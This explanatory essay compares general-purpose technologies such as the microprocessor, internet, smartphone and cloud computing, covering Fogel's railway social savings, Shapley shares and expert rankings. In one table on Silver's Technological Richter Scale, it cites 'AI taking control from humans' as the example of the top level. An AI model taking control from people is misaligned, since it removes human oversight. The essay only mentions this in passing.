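# Comparing the societal impact of general-purpose technologies, and what the comparison implies for AI

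## What a general-purpose technology is, and the four computing technologies compared

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the early 1990s to explain why a few inventions seem to drive eras of growth. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb show in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that interest in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper levelled off after 2010 and picked up again after 2016. Many of the newer citations come from papers about AI.

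People often say that AI will be "as big as the internet". They could mean that AI will add as much to economic output, that as many people will use it, that people will be as unwilling to give it up, or that it will change work and politics as much. A technology can have a large effect on one of these measures and a small effect on another. For example, people can spend every evening using a technology that barely raises output per hour. Checking the claim therefore requires choosing a measure, finding out how the internet did on it, and asking whether AI is similar enough for the comparison to be useful.

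Four terms come up often in this work. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Because it is a residual, it includes the effects of new technology and of anything else statisticians failed to measure. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology, including the substitutes people would have used. Without email, for example, offices would have sent many more faxes. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, such as the share of earlier general-purpose technologies that raised productivity growth within twenty years of going on sale.

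### The three criteria

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set three conditions for a general-purpose technology. It should spread to most sectors, it should get better over time and so keep lowering costs, and it should lead to inventions in the sectors that use it. The wording of the first two comes from Jovanovic and Rousseau, who have compared electricity with information technology.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to show why wide use alone doesn't make a technology general-purpose. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb spread about as widely as any invention can. As workplaces installed it, people saw better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour rose. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level, but its growth rate returned to what it had been. For example, an invention that raises output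 per hour by 2% in total and takes twenty years to spread adds roughly 0.1 percentage points a year to growth for those twenty years, and nothing afterwards.

Continued improvement changes this, because a better version is available by the time everyone owns the first. Inventions by the users change it more. Factories used to drive their machines with belts from a central shaft turned by a steam engine. Replacing the belts with a dynamo, wires and a motor saved energy, but that alone would have raised growth only temporarily, as the light bulb did. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey explain in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that once each machine had its own motor, the machines that used the most power no longer had to stand nearest the shaft, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. That rearrangement helped to make Ford's assembly line possible.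 Baily and colleagues picture the result as a series of overlapping light bulbs, with each new invention giving growth its own temporary push.

The third condition also creates a feedback loop between the technology and its users. A better chip makes it worthwhile for a bank to write software that its old chips couldn't run. The bank then buys more chips, and the bigger market pays for research on the next chip, which makes further software worthwhile for the bank and for firms that had no use for the old chip. Inventors in a single field tend to run into diminishing returns because they make the easy improvements first. The loop counteracts this, and Agrawal and colleagues treat it as the feature that separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones. In computing the loop is shorter because chip designers use computers themselves.

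### Which technologies make the list

The best-known list of general-purpose technologies has 24 entries and comes from *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. Baily and colleagues use a version with 16, which leaves out the wheel, bronze, the airplane and biotechnology, among others.

| First impact | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BCE | Domestication of plants, writing, iron |
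| Early Middle Ages | Waterwheel |
| 15th century | Three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| 18th century | Factory system, steam engine |
| 19th century | Railway, internal combustion engine |
| Early 20th century | Electricity, motor vehicle, mass production |
| Late 20th century | Lean production, computer, internet |

Some of these are ways of organising work rather than machines, such as lean production, the Japanese system of manufacturing with very little stock on hand. The list includes the computer and the internet but has no separate entry for the microprocessor, presumably because "computer" covers it. Smartphones and cloud computing are missing. Baily and colleagues mention them only in passing, the smartphone as one of the devices that cheap chips made worth building, and the cloud as an invention that lets computers spend more of their time working.

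Other authors count general-purpose technologies differently. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) compares AI with just three predecessors: steam, electricity, and information and communications technology. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) gives five examples and counts computers and the internet separately. The ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, treats computers, the internet and smartphones as a single recent example. The four computing technologies might therefore count as one case, two or four, depending on the source, which makes it hard to get a base rate by counting.

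### The dispute over the concept

Critics have objected to this looseness. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, reviewing the 2005 book, pointed out that a general-purpose technology is a technique that works together with a lot of other techniques, and "How many is a lot the reader must decide". Mokyr (2006) also asked why ships are on the list when the screw, which goes into almost every mechanical device, is not. Alexander Field, another economic historian, made a different objection in 2011. The cotton gin had arguably enormous effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tip pen has many purposes and hardly mattered. If generality is such a poor guide to importance, it is not obvious what the category is for.

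Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter test. They ask for six characteristics:

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of others that support it.
2. It makes many later inventions possible.
3. Some of those inventions transform economic, social or political life.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has a wide array of applications.
6. It starts out crude and grows more complex.

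The felt-tip pen fails the fourth criterion because a pencil or a ballpoint can replace it. The paper says the same of the screw, which is a little harder to accept. It doesn't treat the cotton gin as a problem for the theory, because the theory doesn't claim that only general-purpose technologies can have large effects.

They test for substitutes by imagining a world without electricity in which everyone turns to the next best alternative. Semaphore and a fast postal service could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer or the internet. The number of inventions that disappear gives a rough idea of how general the technology has become.

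They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, and say that economics is full of such categories. No particular number of competitors turns an oligopoly into a competitive market, yet economists find both concepts useful. Their answer seems right for building theories, which is what they want the concept of a general-purpose technology for. It is less helpful for forecasting, because someone working out how often general-purpose technologies have produced some result needs to know how many there have been, and the list can have three entries or 24.

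A more damaging objection concerns productivity. Many models of general-purpose technologies predict a productivity bonus as such a technology spreads. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014), Ristuccia and Solomou assembled data on manufacturers' use of electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost from electric power, only gains that varied widely. This casts doubt on the theory, because electricity should be one of its best examples. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas had raised a similar doubt in 2004, when they found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than those citing some other kinds, such as chemical inventions.

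Bekar and colleagues easily answer the objection about patents. An inventor who patents a washing machine has no reason to cite electricity, so the citations miss most of what electricity made possible. On productivity, they answer that their definition doesn't require a jump in growth, although Jovanovic and Rousseau's does include a lasting effect on the whole economy. Their example is the laser, which has all six characteristics. Hospitals, shops and astronomers use lasers, and many inventions depend on them, but the laser fitted so easily into the existing economy that it caused no great upheaval. In simulations of a model by Carlaw and Lipsey, several general-purpose technologies are usually in use at once, at different stages of development, and more often than not their effects cancel out in the national figures.

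The answer preserves the category but makes it less useful for prediction. If a general-purpose technology may or may not raise measured productivity growth, we cannot tell how much AI will add just from knowing that it is one. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI qualifies, but they leave the size of its effect open. The label does give us a reason to expect inventions from AI's users, and a first idea of which past cases to look at.

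### The microprocessor

A microprocessor puts a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out instructions, on a single chip. The first one on the market began with an order from Busicom, a Japanese firm, which asked Intel for a set of custom calculator chips. Intel's Ted Hoff suggested a small general-purpose computer on four chips instead, and Federico Faggin fitted the processor's 2,300 transistors onto one of them. According to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*, Intel saw that other customers might want the design and secured the right to sell it to them. The chip went on general sale as the Intel 4004 in November 1971. Texas Instruments had a rival chip at about the same time, and the IEEE Computer Society thinks we will probably never know which company had a working microprocessor in its laboratory first.

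Computers made arithmetic cheap, and the microprocessor made the hardware cheap and small enough to put inside products that people don't think of as computers. The impact of cheaper arithmetic depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the number of applications grew rapidly once the price fell. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said that the world needed about five computers, which would be a sensible forecast if people wanted only a fixed amount of arithmetic.

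There is little dispute that the microprocessor meets the three criteria. Manufacturers now put chips even in inexpensive toys. The largest chips have tens of billions of transistors, up from 2,300 in 1971, and the cost of computing has fallen. Users of the electronic computer went on to invent office software, cash machines and the equipment that routes internet traffic. Mokyr, despite the complaints about ships, accepts microprocessors as a direct input into the making of many other goods. Bekar and colleagues judge that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but they decline to say when it became one. The microprocessor arrived in the middle of that period and probably contributed as much to the change as any other single invention.

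### The internet

The internet is a set of shared rules that lets separate computer networks exchange data. Its designers published the basic protocol in 1974, and for nearly two decades its users were mostly researchers and government bodies. Commercial traffic became possible in the early 1990s, and the internet became a business proposition in about 1995. It lowered the cost of communicating and of copying and searching for information. It also made tracking what people do much cheaper.

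By 2000, American firms had adopted the internet widely enough for Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein to study its use across 86,879 business establishments. They separated basic uses, such as email and web browsing, from advanced ones, such as the software that runs a company's internal planning. Advanced uses were more common in big cities, and basic uses were somewhat more common in small towns and rural areas. Agrawal and colleagues argue that cheap communication was most valuable to remote firms. Advanced uses, in their view, required firms to work out new processes, which was easier in cities because more people there had the necessary skills.

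This is an example of the third criterion, though the process did not always go smoothly. Insurers that owned their sales agencies adopted the internet faster than insurers that sold through independent agents. An independent agent could sell a competitor's policy to a customer who had come through the insurer's website, so these insurers had to adapt their systems first. Improvement is the easiest criterion to check, and the internet meets it because connections are now much faster than dial-up, so the internet qualifies as a general-purpose technology.

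### The smartphone

A smartphone is a pocket computer with a permanent connection to the internet. Business users had phones with email well before 2007, but the mass market began that year, when Apple released the iPhone. In 2008 Apple and Google opened stores where outside developers could offer their own software. Smartphones made it cheap to be online away from a desk. Buyers also got a camera, a map and location sensing at little or no extra cost.

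The smartphone improved quickly, though largely because the chips and networks behind it did. It also prompted inventions such as ride-hailing, which depends on the driver and passenger both carrying one. Wide use is harder to judge, because it can refer to people or to production. Most adults in rich countries own a smartphone and would hate to lose it. But a bank or a steelworks could carry on without smartphones by using laptops and ordinary phones, whereas it could not carry on without computers. Bekar and colleagues mention the cell phone among the technologies related to the computer, which seems about right when considering how goods are made. Somebody who cares more about how people spend their day could reasonably disagree.

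### Rented computing

Cloud computing means renting storage and processing over the internet from a company that owns the machines. In the 1960s, users connected to large remote computers from a terminal over the telephone line, and StorageNewsletter's *History (2006): Storage in Cloud* calls the cloud the modern equivalent of that arrangement. The current version dates from 14 March 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage at 15 cents per gigabyte a month (Channel Futures, 2016). In August, Amazon began renting out servers by the hour.

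Renting servers made it cheaper to get started. A firm didn't have to buy servers first or guess how many it would need, though an hour on a rented server wasn't necessarily cheaper than an hour on one it owned. One of the three customers that Amazon named at the launch was CastingWords, a small transcription company. It advertised itself as a podcast service, but its founder said in Amazon's retrospective on those early customers that most of the work came from radio shows, preachers and market researchers.

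Cloud computing has clearly improved. Amazon started with one type of server in one region and now offers more than 1,200 types across 39 regions, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026). Firms in most industries rent computing, and many young companies have built products on it. But the cloud has a workable substitute, because a company could buy its own servers, as companies did before 2006. It would pay more up front and leave many of the machines idle for much of the day, which could put a start-up out of business. Even so, using computers less efficiently is much less harmful than having none, which supports the decision by Baily and colleagues to treat the cloud as a complement to the computer. Rented computing also depends on microprocessors in the data centre and an internet connection to reach them, so some of the impact attributed to the cloud should be attributed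 to those two technologies.

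## Deciding what to compare when the technologies depend on one another

Anyone who wants to compare the smartphone with the microprocessor first has to decide which effects to attribute to each. A smartphone contains microprocessors, does little without a network, and relies on rented servers for many of its services. When somebody orders a taxi with an app, the phone reports where they are, the network carries the request, a server in a data centre finds a driver, and microprocessors do the calculations at every step. A study of any one of these four technologies could reasonably include the whole value of the ride, so adding the four studies' totals together would count the ride four times. AI makes this harder because most people reach it through phones, networks and cloud services that already existed.

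### Double counting

Adding up what a country would lose without each technology can overstate their combined value, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country would gain 40 a year from processors alone, 10 from networks alone, and 100 from having both. If a country with both lost its processors, its gain would fall from 100 to 10, a loss of 90. If it lost its networks instead, its gain would fall from 100 to 40, a loss of 60. The two losses add up to 150, which is 50% more than the country gains from having both technologies.

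Both removal calculations are correct, but 50 of the 100 exists only when processors and networks work together, so removing either one destroys that 50. Adding the two losses therefore counts it twice, while adding the stand-alone values, 40 and 10, leaves it out.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain into shares that add up to the total. Each technology's share is the gain it adds when it arrives, averaged over all the orders in which the technologies could arrive one at a time.

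| Order of arrival | Processors add | Networks add |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, then networks | 40 | 60 |
| Networks, then processors | 90 | 10 |
| Average | 65 | 35 |

The shares come to 100. In effect, each technology gets its stand-alone value plus half of the joint 50.

This gives both orders equal weight by convention. That is acceptable for processors and networks, because telephone networks existed long before 1971. It makes less sense for smartphones, which could not have arrived before microprocessors. But if we drop the impossible order, the smartphone gets all of the joint value because it came later, which seems like too much credit.

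The shares also depend on how we list the technologies. If we split the network into cables and routing equipment, neither of any use without the other, the same calculation gives processors about 57 and the two network technologies about 43 between them, though nothing about the country has changed. The calculation also requires estimates of what processors and networks would each contribute alone, here 40 and 10, and nobody has ever observed a modern economy with today's networks and no processors.

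For most purposes, the removal figure is more useful than the Shapley split. It estimates what we would lose without the technology, which is something people want to know, and it is fine to use as long as nobody adds it to the figure for another technology. The Shapley split is useful for someone who needs to divide a total among technologies.

The same overlap occurs in real estimates. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, estimates the value of Henry Ford's production line in 1916. Ford had cut the price of a Model T from $960 to $360 in seven years, and the saving on that year's cars came to about 1% of American GDP. But electric motors helped make the assembly line possible, so a study of electricity could include part of the same 1%.

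### Fogel's railways

An analyst who imagines history without a technology has to say what people would have used instead. The best-known attempt to do this concerns American railways. Historians used to regard them as indispensable to the country's growth, partly because they had taken so much freight from canals and rivers. The economic historian Robert Fogel pointed out that a very small difference in cost could explain the switch.

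Fogel's *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) describes a merchant who sells wheat at 90 cents a bushel and keeps 9 cents as profit. If a railway cuts shipping costs by 2 cents a bushel, the merchant's profit rises by 22%, so every merchant has a strong reason to switch from boats to rail. Yet the saving on all the wheat would be just $3.3 million, in an economy that produced about $12 billion a year. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* (2013) applies the point to Facebook's victory over Friendster, an earlier social network. Winning was worth a great deal to Facebook, but people would have had a social network even if Friendster had won.

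Fogel's measure, the social saving, is the extra cost of doing without a technology by using the next best alternative:

Social saving = (unit cost of the alternative − unit cost of the technology) × quantity used with the technology

If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel's 1962 estimate covered wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from Midwestern cities to the East and South in 1890. Boats were cheaper per mile. Moving a ton of wheat one mile between Chicago and New York cost about 0.14 cents by water and 0.52 cents by rail. Water routes were 70% longer on average, but the freight bill would still have been $38 million lower without railways. Fogel then added the costs that water rates left out.

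| Extra cost of doing without railways, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Lost cargo | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks of food | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Canal and river works paid for by taxes | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

Fogel found a clever way to price two drawbacks of water transport, by estimating how much extra food the eastern cities would have had to keep in store without the railway. Defenders of the railway had always said that boats were slow and that the water routes closed for five months of the year, but nobody had put a price on either. Allowing one month for slow boats and five for the closure gives half a year's shipments, worth about $297 million. Interest on that sum at 6% comes to $18 million a year, and storage to about $30 million.

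The total of $70 million was 0.6% of gross national product. Fogel called it about 1% of national income and estimated that losing that much would have set the economy back three months.

If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have been more than a third of national product, even though the trains would have been no better. Railways and waterways were substitutes, so the removal test errs in the opposite direction from the example with processors and networks. Losing either one would have done little harm while the other remained, but losing both would have been a disaster.

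Fogel's 1964 book added the shorter journeys from farms to the nearest big market, where the alternative to rail was often a wagon. Without railroads, farmers would have abandoned some land because it was so far from water that carting the crops would have cost more than they were worth. Fogel planned 37 extra canals, totaling 5,000 miles, to see how much of this land could have stayed in use, and checked the gradients on maps. With other freight included, but not passengers, the social saving came to at most 4.7% of national product.

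Lance Davis, reviewing the book decades later, says its main conclusion is that there would have been a three-month delay if railways had never existed. That seems too short, because three months corresponds to the 1% for long-distance farm products. By the same arithmetic, 4.7% corresponds to about fourteen months.

### Objections to the social saving

Some critics thought Fogel's figure too high. The formula assumes that people would have shipped the same goods over the same distances at the higher price, when in fact they would have shipped less. Fogel chose this assumption to get an upper limit, and in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979) he agreed that historians should now estimate how demand responds to price. Leunig reports that a moderate response would cut the saving on farm products by 28%.

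The social saving formula assumes that people would have bought the same amount at the old price, which makes it unusable for computing. Suppose a country spends 1% of its income on computing and the price has fallen to a thousandth of what it was. Buying the same amount at the old price would take ten times the country's income, so the formula gives a social saving of 999% of income. If people would instead have spent the same total whatever the price, the benefit to users is about 7% of income, which is large compared with the 1% spent but possible.

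Other critics thought the figure too low. Peter McClelland doubted that canals could have taken all the extra traffic at the same cost. Fogel had already noted that the Erie Canal, the most likely bottleneck, was carrying 3.2 million tons a year and had room for 10 million. In the 1979 reply, he calculated that doubling the cost of building the extra canals would raise the saving on farm products only from 1.8% to 1.9% of national product. McClelland also objected that the method uses prices where it should use costs. Allowing for railway rates above cost, and for the extra freight that lower rates would have attracted, raised that saving to 1.93%.

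Paul David's objection was harder to answer. Cheap transport lets other industries grow, and if larger factories are more efficient, their savings come on top of the savings on freight. David thought the full benefit might be ten times Fogel's figure, but did not name any industries. Fogel tested the objection on what looked like the best case for it, the Bessemer steelworks that supplied the rails, and found an extra gain of 0.06% of national product. Leunig suggests Sears as a better candidate. Its mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages by 1897, and its business needed fast, reliable delivery across the country, which canals could not have provided.

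More recent estimates are much larger. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimate that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that feasible new canals would have made up only 13% of the loss, much less than Fogel had expected. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg then studied manufacturing. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of their project, national productivity would have been 28% lower in 1890 without railways.

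That is six times Fogel's 4.7%, mostly because the two methods make different assumptions about the rest of the economy. Crafts (2004) explains in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology* that savings on transport equal the gain to the whole economy only if competition is perfect everywhere else and larger firms are no more efficient than small ones. Hornbeck and Rotemberg drop the assumption that other markets work well. In their account, many manufacturers used less labour and fewer materials than was efficient, so when railways let these firms expand, each extra dollar of inputs produced more than a dollar of output.

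The 28% comes from a model of how the entire country would have adjusted, so it is hypothetical, as Fogel's canals were. But the model drops a weak assumption, and its result makes 4.7% hard to defend as an upper limit on what railways were worth. Fogel's lesson about substitutes still applies, so anyone valuing the smartphone has to subtract the value of what people would have done with a laptop and an ordinary phone. Growth accounting, by contrast, credits a technology with its contribution to growth without subtracting what its substitutes would have contributed.

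### Without the invention or without the inventor

Fogel imagined a world in which nobody ever built a railway. A biographer of an inventor, or a government deciding whether to fund an inventor, instead needs to imagine a world in which that person or firm failed but others could still try to invent the same thing.

The value of an invention is easy to confuse with the inventor's personal contribution. Leunig cites Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that all the steam engines in Britain were worth about 0.2% of GDP in 1800, and that James Watt's improvements accounted for roughly half of that. That half is the value of Watt's design compared with the older engines. It is Watt's personal contribution only if nobody else would have made similar improvements. If a rival would have made them five years later, Watt contributed only five years of the benefit.

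The microprocessor is a clear case because several firms, including Intel and Texas Instruments, were close to it at the same time. Garrett AiResearch finished a set of processor chips for the US Navy's F-14 fighter in 1970, though the Navy kept it secret until 1998. Four-Phase Systems, a Californian start-up, had designed a processor chip for its own computers. The Garrett and Four-Phase designs both spread the processor over several chips, so whether they count as microprocessors depends on the definition. All four firms took advantage of manufacturers' ability to fit more transistors on a chip every year. By about 1970, there was nearly room for a whole processor.

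Sociologists have collected cases like this for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus and the telephone, that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes likely once its components exist and enough people want it. Robert Merton went further in the 1960s and suggested that other people would also have made many of the discoveries credited to one person if they had not stopped work when they saw the first publication.

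We can't judge how common simultaneous inventions are from a list of them, because the list leaves out inventions that only one person made. The count also depends on how loosely we describe each invention, since two firms may both have invented "a processor on a chip" but produced designs suited to different uses. Even so, there is strong evidence that if Intel had turned down the calculator order that led to the 4004, somebody else would probably have been selling microprocessors within a year or two. If so, the value of Intel's work is the value of having microprocessors slightly sooner, plus any advantages of Intel's design. The value of the microprocessor itself is far larger, and is the one to compare with the value of the internet.

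A world that never gets a technology becomes harder to describe the longer it lasts. Without the microprocessor, people would have kept improving the computers of 1970, much as Americans dig more canals in Fogel's imagined world without railroads. In the real world, engineers abandoned many of those improvements because the microprocessor made them pointless. Leunig makes the same point about canals, whose costs Fogel had to estimate long after people had stopped trying to improve them.

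### Period, place and people

Estimates for different years are rarely comparable. Dan Bogart found that turnpikes, the toll roads of eighteenth-century England, were worth at least 1.65% of national income in 1815. That is eight times von Tunzelmann's figure for steam in 1800, when steam power was only beginning to spread. A study of steam that stopped in 1800 would be as misleading as one of smartphones that stopped in 2009. *Time is money* (Leunig 2006) covers British passenger railways from 1843 to 1912, by which time their social saving had reached 14% of national income.

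A technology's measured impact depends on where it is studied, because the available alternatives differ. Railways were worth between 20% and 40% of national income in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals. Cinema was worth 2.3% of GDP in the United States in 1938 and 0.32% in Britain, largely because live entertainment was cheaper in Britain. The measured impact also depends on the size of the area studied. Chicago overtook St Louis as the trading centre of the West because it had better railway connections, so a study of Chicago alone would count some business that had moved from elsewhere as a gain.

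The comparison also depends on whose gains and losses are included. Britain exported about half the output of its cotton mills during the industrial revolution, and the price of cotton goods fell steeply, so foreign customers received much of the benefit. Crafts cites an estimate that the growth of the industry was worth about 11% of British income in 1841. Without an adjustment for the falling price of exports, the figure would have been 25%. The larger figures for American railways raise a similar problem. A summary of an earlier version of Hornbeck and Rotemberg's work, from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, attributes much of the gain to a larger American population. Some of those people would presumably have worked in another country otherwise, and a study of the whole world would have to subtract what they would have produced there.

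An analyst should therefore write down five choices before looking at any results. The table gives Fogel's choices in 1962 and one possible set for the smartphone.

| Choice | Fogel's railways | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Long-distance rail freight of four farm products | Handsets and app stores, but not mobile networks |
| Counterfactual | Boats and wagons at 1890 costs | Laptops and ordinary mobile phones |
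| Period | 1890 | 2007 to 2025 |
| Place | United States | United States |
| Whose gains and losses | All Americans, with transfers between them cancelling out | Users, app developers, and the taxi drivers and camera makers who lost business |

If the same study compared the smartphone with a world without mobile phones of any kind, the result would also include the effects of calls and text messages, which people had been making and sending on ordinary phones for years before the iPhone.

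## Ranking technologies by judgement

The quickest way to compare technologies is to ask knowledgeable people to rank them. Magazines, broadcasters and professional bodies do this often, usually for an anniversary. These rankings can reflect effects that economic statistics miss, such as painless surgery. But a judge who ranks the internet above the microprocessor rarely states the boundary, counterfactual or period behind that choice, so two panels that disagree may have answered different questions.

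### The Wharton list

For its thirtieth anniversary in 2009, the American television programme *Nightly Business Report* worked with Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, to list the top 30 innovations of the previous 30 years. Eight judges from the school chose and ranked the 30 from about 1,200 suggestions by viewers and readers. The internet came first, followed by personal computers, mobile phones and email. Microprocessors came seventh, behind DNA sequencing and MRI scanners. Smartphones and cloud computing have no entries of their own; the iPhone and Amazon's rented servers were both less than three years old at the time.

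The press release, reprinted in Government Technology's *30 Most Important Innovations from Last 30 Years*, sets out seven criteria. In short, the judges asked whether each innovation:

1. had a direct or material effect on quality of life
2. met a compelling need
3. was a fresh breakthrough with a "wow" factor
4. changed how companies do business
5. made the use of resources more efficient
6. set off a stream of further innovations
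7. created a vast new industry

The first three favour things that people can see and hold. Hardly anybody has felt a need for a microprocessor. They wanted a computer or phone that contained one, so a judge thinking about quality of life will naturally credit the phone. The microprocessor should do best on efficiency, further innovations and new industries, because every computer and mobile phone on the list contains at least one. Two of the judges said these effects mattered most. George Day told Knowledge at Wharton that "a bigger innovation is one that spawns other innovations", and Ian MacMillan put the most weight on innovations that create whole industries. By those standards, it is hard to see how the mobile phone could beat the microprocessor. The organisers published neither scores nor weights, so nobody outside the panel can work out why the phone ranked higher.

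The "wow" criterion is the oddest of the seven. Karl Ulrich, another judge, defended it on the grounds that surprise gets users' attention and creates a barrier to competitors. Those are good reasons to expect a product to sell, but they have little to do with how much it changes society. Surprise also fades as people get used to a technology, so inventions lose points for having become part of ordinary life. A panel that wants to measure impact should leave the criterion out, because it measures novelty.

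The ranking also depends on how the organisers divided up the entries. They combined the internet with broadband and the web, and desktop computers with laptops, but they listed email, online shopping (15th) and social networking (20th) separately. Most people would count all three as part of what the internet did. Either the judges left them out when they scored the internet, in which case it came first without them, or they included them and counted the same benefits twice. Urenio Watch's *Top 25 Innovations* (2005), which reports the choices of a panel convened for CNN in 2005, lists personal computers (third) separately from portable computers (seventh). That panel also required its innovations to be "readily recognizable by most Americans", which makes it hard for a component to qualify.

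### How other panels ordered the same technologies

Two other panels considered longer periods and reached different results. The National Academy of Engineering (2000) ranked the engineering achievements that did most for quality of life in the twentieth century. *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel* (Fallows, 2013), published in *The Atlantic*, ranked the innovations that have done most to shape modern life, based on the choices of 12 scientists, historians and technologists.

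| | Academy, 2000 | Wharton, 2009 | *The Atlantic*, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 100 years | 30 years | About 6,000 years |
| Chips | 5 (electronics) | 7 (microprocessors) | 4 (semiconductor electronics) |
| Computers | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Internet | 13 | 1 | 9 |
| Mobile phones | No entry | 3 | No entry |

The order within each column can be compared across lists, but the positions cannot, because ninth place among all inventions since the wheel is more impressive than first place among those from a 30-year period. The Academy and *The Atlantic* put chips above both computers and the internet, while Wharton put them below both. Part of the difference comes from the labels, since "electronics" includes radio valves and transistors, whereas "microprocessors" are a single kind of chip. The Academy's committee also met in December 1999, before most homes had broadband.

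The Academy's entries were partly the result of bargaining. According to Physics Today's *Engineers Proclaim Top Achievements of 20th Century* (2000), 29 engineering societies made nominations, often only from their own fields. The committee cut 105 nominations to 48 and merged many of those into broader categories, combining bridges, tunnels and roads into an entry for the interstate highway system. Its chairman, Guyford Stever, wanted space technology in first place because of the Moon landing, but after some heated arguments the committee put spacecraft twelfth.

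*The Atlantic* asked each panellist for 25 ranked choices. It converted the rankings into scores, weighted by how many panellists supported an entry and how strongly, but did not publish the weights. One panellist ranked by date of invention instead of importance. Anaesthesia made the list, at number 46, only because another panellist pushed hard for it. Fallows asked whether it would be worse to lose anaesthesia or the personal computer, and would have put anaesthesia in the top ten, well above the computer.

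With so few judges, the lower places depend heavily on who was on the panel. The top places are more reliable. Ten of *The Atlantic*'s 12 panellists nominated the printing press, and five ranked it in their top three. Readers can reasonably take seriously what several panels agree on, such as the great importance of electricity, and ignore the difference between fourth and seventh place.

### The Technological Richter Scale

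Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, proposed the Technological Richter Scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. It rates technologies one at a time on ten levels. The lowest five run from a thought in the shower to the leading brand of windscreen wipers, and the upper five cover technologies with effects beyond their own field. The table uses the levels and examples quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

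| Level | Description | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), microwave oven, VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), blockchain, social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disrupting the whole of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
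| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses the scale to collect expert forecasts of AI's impact and gives the rise of humans as an example of a 10.

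Silver borrowed from the earthquake scale, so each level of his scale is supposed to be ten times as powerful as the one below and ten times as rare.

The tenfold step works for earthquakes because there is something to measure. Charles Richter calculated magnitude from how far the needle of a standard seismograph moved. Each extra level means ten times as much movement but about 32 times as much energy, so even for earthquakes the size of the step depends on the unit. Silver doesn't give a unit for technology. The scale could measure money, lives or hours, and a technology might go up a level on one of these and down on another.

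If each step is literally tenfold, agriculture, which is somewhere in the 9s, is worth between 1,000 and 10,000 inventions like the Post-it note, which is at 6.0. That seems far too low, since most of the world's population would starve without agriculture. Either the steps are much larger than tenfold or the numbers are only a ranking. If they are a ranking, differences between levels have no fixed size, and an average of several people's ratings is hard to interpret.

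The claim that each level is about ten times rarer than the one below is easier to check. For levels 6 to 8 it is true more or less by definition, because a century has ten decades and a decade has ten years. For level 9, Silver says that you can count the examples on one or two hands. Five 9s would imply about fifty 8s, and ten would imply a hundred. Yet *The Atlantic*'s panel, choosing from everything since the wheel, ranked the nail 47th and the combine harvester 50th, and it would be odd to rate either an 8, level with electricity. The longest list of general-purpose technologies has 24 entries, and some of those are 9s on Silver's scale. There don't seem to be enough 8s for the rule to hold. The 8s are also bunched in time, since all three of Silver's examples spread within the last century and a half.

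Impact also means different things at different levels of the scale. Silver rates credit cards and social media by their effect on everyday life, but puts nuclear weapons at 9 because they could have destroyed humanity. That is a defensible reason to consider them important, but it means the scale sometimes measures what a technology has done and sometimes what it might do. The two can be very different for a new technology.

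Mowshowitz likes the scale but disputes several placements, mainly that of the blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies. Silver puts it in the 7s, above the microwave oven. Mowshowitz asked readers to compare the blockchain with various 6s, and it lost so badly that he moved it to a low 6 at best. Microwaves then lost heavily to the real 7s. Electricity beat both the internet and cars, which suggests the 8s cover a wide range. Mowshowitz also thinks Silver underrates credit cards, at least if debit cards count too, and that mobile phones could be a 7 or an 8.

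Asking people to choose between two technologies is a good method because it is easier than giving each a number. John Doerr, a technology investor on *The Atlantic*'s panel, worked through his personal top 25 the same way. However, readers of one blog are not a representative sample, and the polls rank the technologies without measuring how far apart they are.

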